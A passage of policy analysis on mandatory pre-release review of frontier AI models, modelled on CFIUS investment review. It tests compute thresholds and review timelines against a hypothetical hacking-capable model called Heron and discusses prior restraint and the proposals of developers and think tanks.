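Staging an AI release can also reduce the danger directly. A hospital or bank that gets a hacking model 30 days before the public can use the time to find and repair its own weaknesses, whereas a 30-day delay to a share purchase only gives CFIUS time to consider the deal.

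But staged access has limits. Most developers want to reach the public eventually, and the limits on who gets access end when they do. Identity checks can fail, and a partner's employee can leak access. Choosing partners also becomes a way to grant valuable favors. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party's committee early access before an election and refusing the other, and the government has published no criteria that would rule this out. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what a partner does. Such criteria would be the nearest AI equivalent of the published rules on which investors CFIUS exempts.

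### A model with 4 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a US start-up with $120 million in revenue trains a model called Heron on 10,000 chips over 46 days, using 4 × 10^25 operations. Heron is an ordinary assistant in most respects but very good at breaking into computer networks. The table shows how the existing and proposed triggers would apply to it.

| Trigger | Does it cover Heron? | When can the start-up tell? |
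|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, above 10^25 operations | Yes, if the start-up offers Heron in the EU | Before training starts |
| SB 53, above 10^26 | No, at 40 percent of the threshold | Before training starts |
| 2024 Senate bill, above 10^26 | No, despite the hacking ability | Before training starts |
| Executive Order 14409, classified hacking benchmark | Probably, but taking part is voluntary | When the NSA tells it |
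| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably not on hacking alone | Hard to say |
| Two-step rule, above 10^25 and then 15 of 20 test intrusions | Yes, if it passes the second step | After testing |

Heron would cross the EU's compute threshold on the twelfth day of training. To reach California's, the start-up would have to use another 6 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning, more than it used on the original run. SB 53's list of catastrophic risks includes a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but that list does not decide which models the law covers. The EU rule covers Heron only because the EU threshold is lower, and it does not detect the hacking either. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured, a rival could match Heron about 16 months later with 10^25 operations and stay out of the EU category too.

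Now suppose the two-step rule applies and its short review copies the CFIUS declaration. The start-up's own testers, using basic tools, record 12 successful intrusions. If the rule let developers decide for themselves whether they had to file, as CFIUS lets parties classify their own products, the start-up would conclude in good faith that it did not. The rule therefore requires every developer above 10^25 to submit its model.

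| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The start-up submits its compute figure, its test results, a copy of Heron without safeguards and a plan to release it to the public |
| 7 | The agency accepts the filing and starts its 30-day assessment |
| 20 | Government testers, with better tools, record 17 successful intrusions |
| 30 | The start-up's own wait ends, and it may release Heron |
| 37 | The agency's time ends, and it asks for a full review |
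| 82 | The first 45 days of the full review end, if the start-up files at once |

The copied rule fails on day 30, when the start-up may lawfully release Heron a week before the agency has to answer. The request on day 37 does not oblige it to withdraw the model. In an investment case, CFIUS can usually rely on the parties to wait because they want a safe harbor, but a start-up with investors to satisfy and a competitor about to launch might not.

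Most of this would be fixed if both periods started on the same day and a request for a full review limited Heron to named partners until the review ended. If the agency took no more than 45 further days, hospitals and banks would have the model from day 30 and the public would have it by day 75.

A 76-day funding lapse starting on day 16 would test the design severely. Under the copied rule, the start-up could still release to everyone on day 30, while the testers were on furlough. If the lapse paused both clocks, nobody outside the company would have Heron until day 106. Under the partner default, partners would get it on day 30 and the public no earlier than day 106. That is a long time for a start-up to go without revenue from its main product, and the company could fairly complain that the government caused the delay.

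### Licensing, prior restraint and the case for a published rule

Defenders of a mandatory trigger start from product safety. Sexton points out that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. He thinks the voluntary system has led to ad hoc governance, with the White House deciding releases through executive orders and export controls. A published rule would set the same terms for every company and let them plan. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable pause in access to American models also pushes customers toward cheaper Chinese ones. It concludes that the country needs the standing body that the June order deliberately avoided creating.

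Many critics of the present system agree with much of this. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but he wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he writes that nobody outside the framework knows which models it covers.

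Other critics object to requiring approval at all, however clearly Congress defines the trigger. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if a laboratory needs approval before it can earn revenue, officials can extract concessions, which could come to include limits on what a model may say. This objection is serious because a precise, published threshold limits which companies officials can call in, but not what they can ask for while a company waits for approval.

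Officials reviewing an AI release could demand political changes in return for approval. The CFIUS process offers a partial safeguard, because a declaration cannot end in conditions. An AI rule could likewise allow officials in the short review only to clear a model or send it for full review. The 2024 bill also confined its tests to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. These limits would make it harder to demand political changes, though an official could still ask for them informally.

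The constitutional objection concerns prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, but they conclude that restricting the release of open models, or access to a model over the internet, would be an administrative prior restraint. They are studying how the law could constrain dangerous AI, not looking for reasons to leave it unregulated.

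In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed advance review of films only if the censor decided within a short, fixed period, obtained a prompt ruling from a court, and bore the burden of proof. A 30-day review that ends in release unless officials act would come much closer to that standard than an open-ended license. CFIUS is a poor model for the requirement of a court ruling, since its statute shields the President's decision to block a deal from judicial review. The 2024 bill offered an appeal only to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department would have made the original decision.

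*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the administration lacks authority to mandate vetting and should build a voluntary process from existing tools. Congress could grant that authority, but the leading developers want different laws. OpenAI's proposal gives the evaluator no power to block a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). *MARKUP* also notes that the threshold definitions and the institutions to assess models mostly do not exist yet.

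A published trigger would not by itself protect a developer from another letter like the one in June, which came three days after a release the government had reportedly approved. Investors who go through CFIUS gain a safe harbor, and a developer that submits its model has a good claim to similar protection, with the government promising not to restrict the release on the same ground without new evidence. Congress would then have to define new evidence. If any jailbreak found after release counts, the promise would do little for developers, because someone nearly always finds one.
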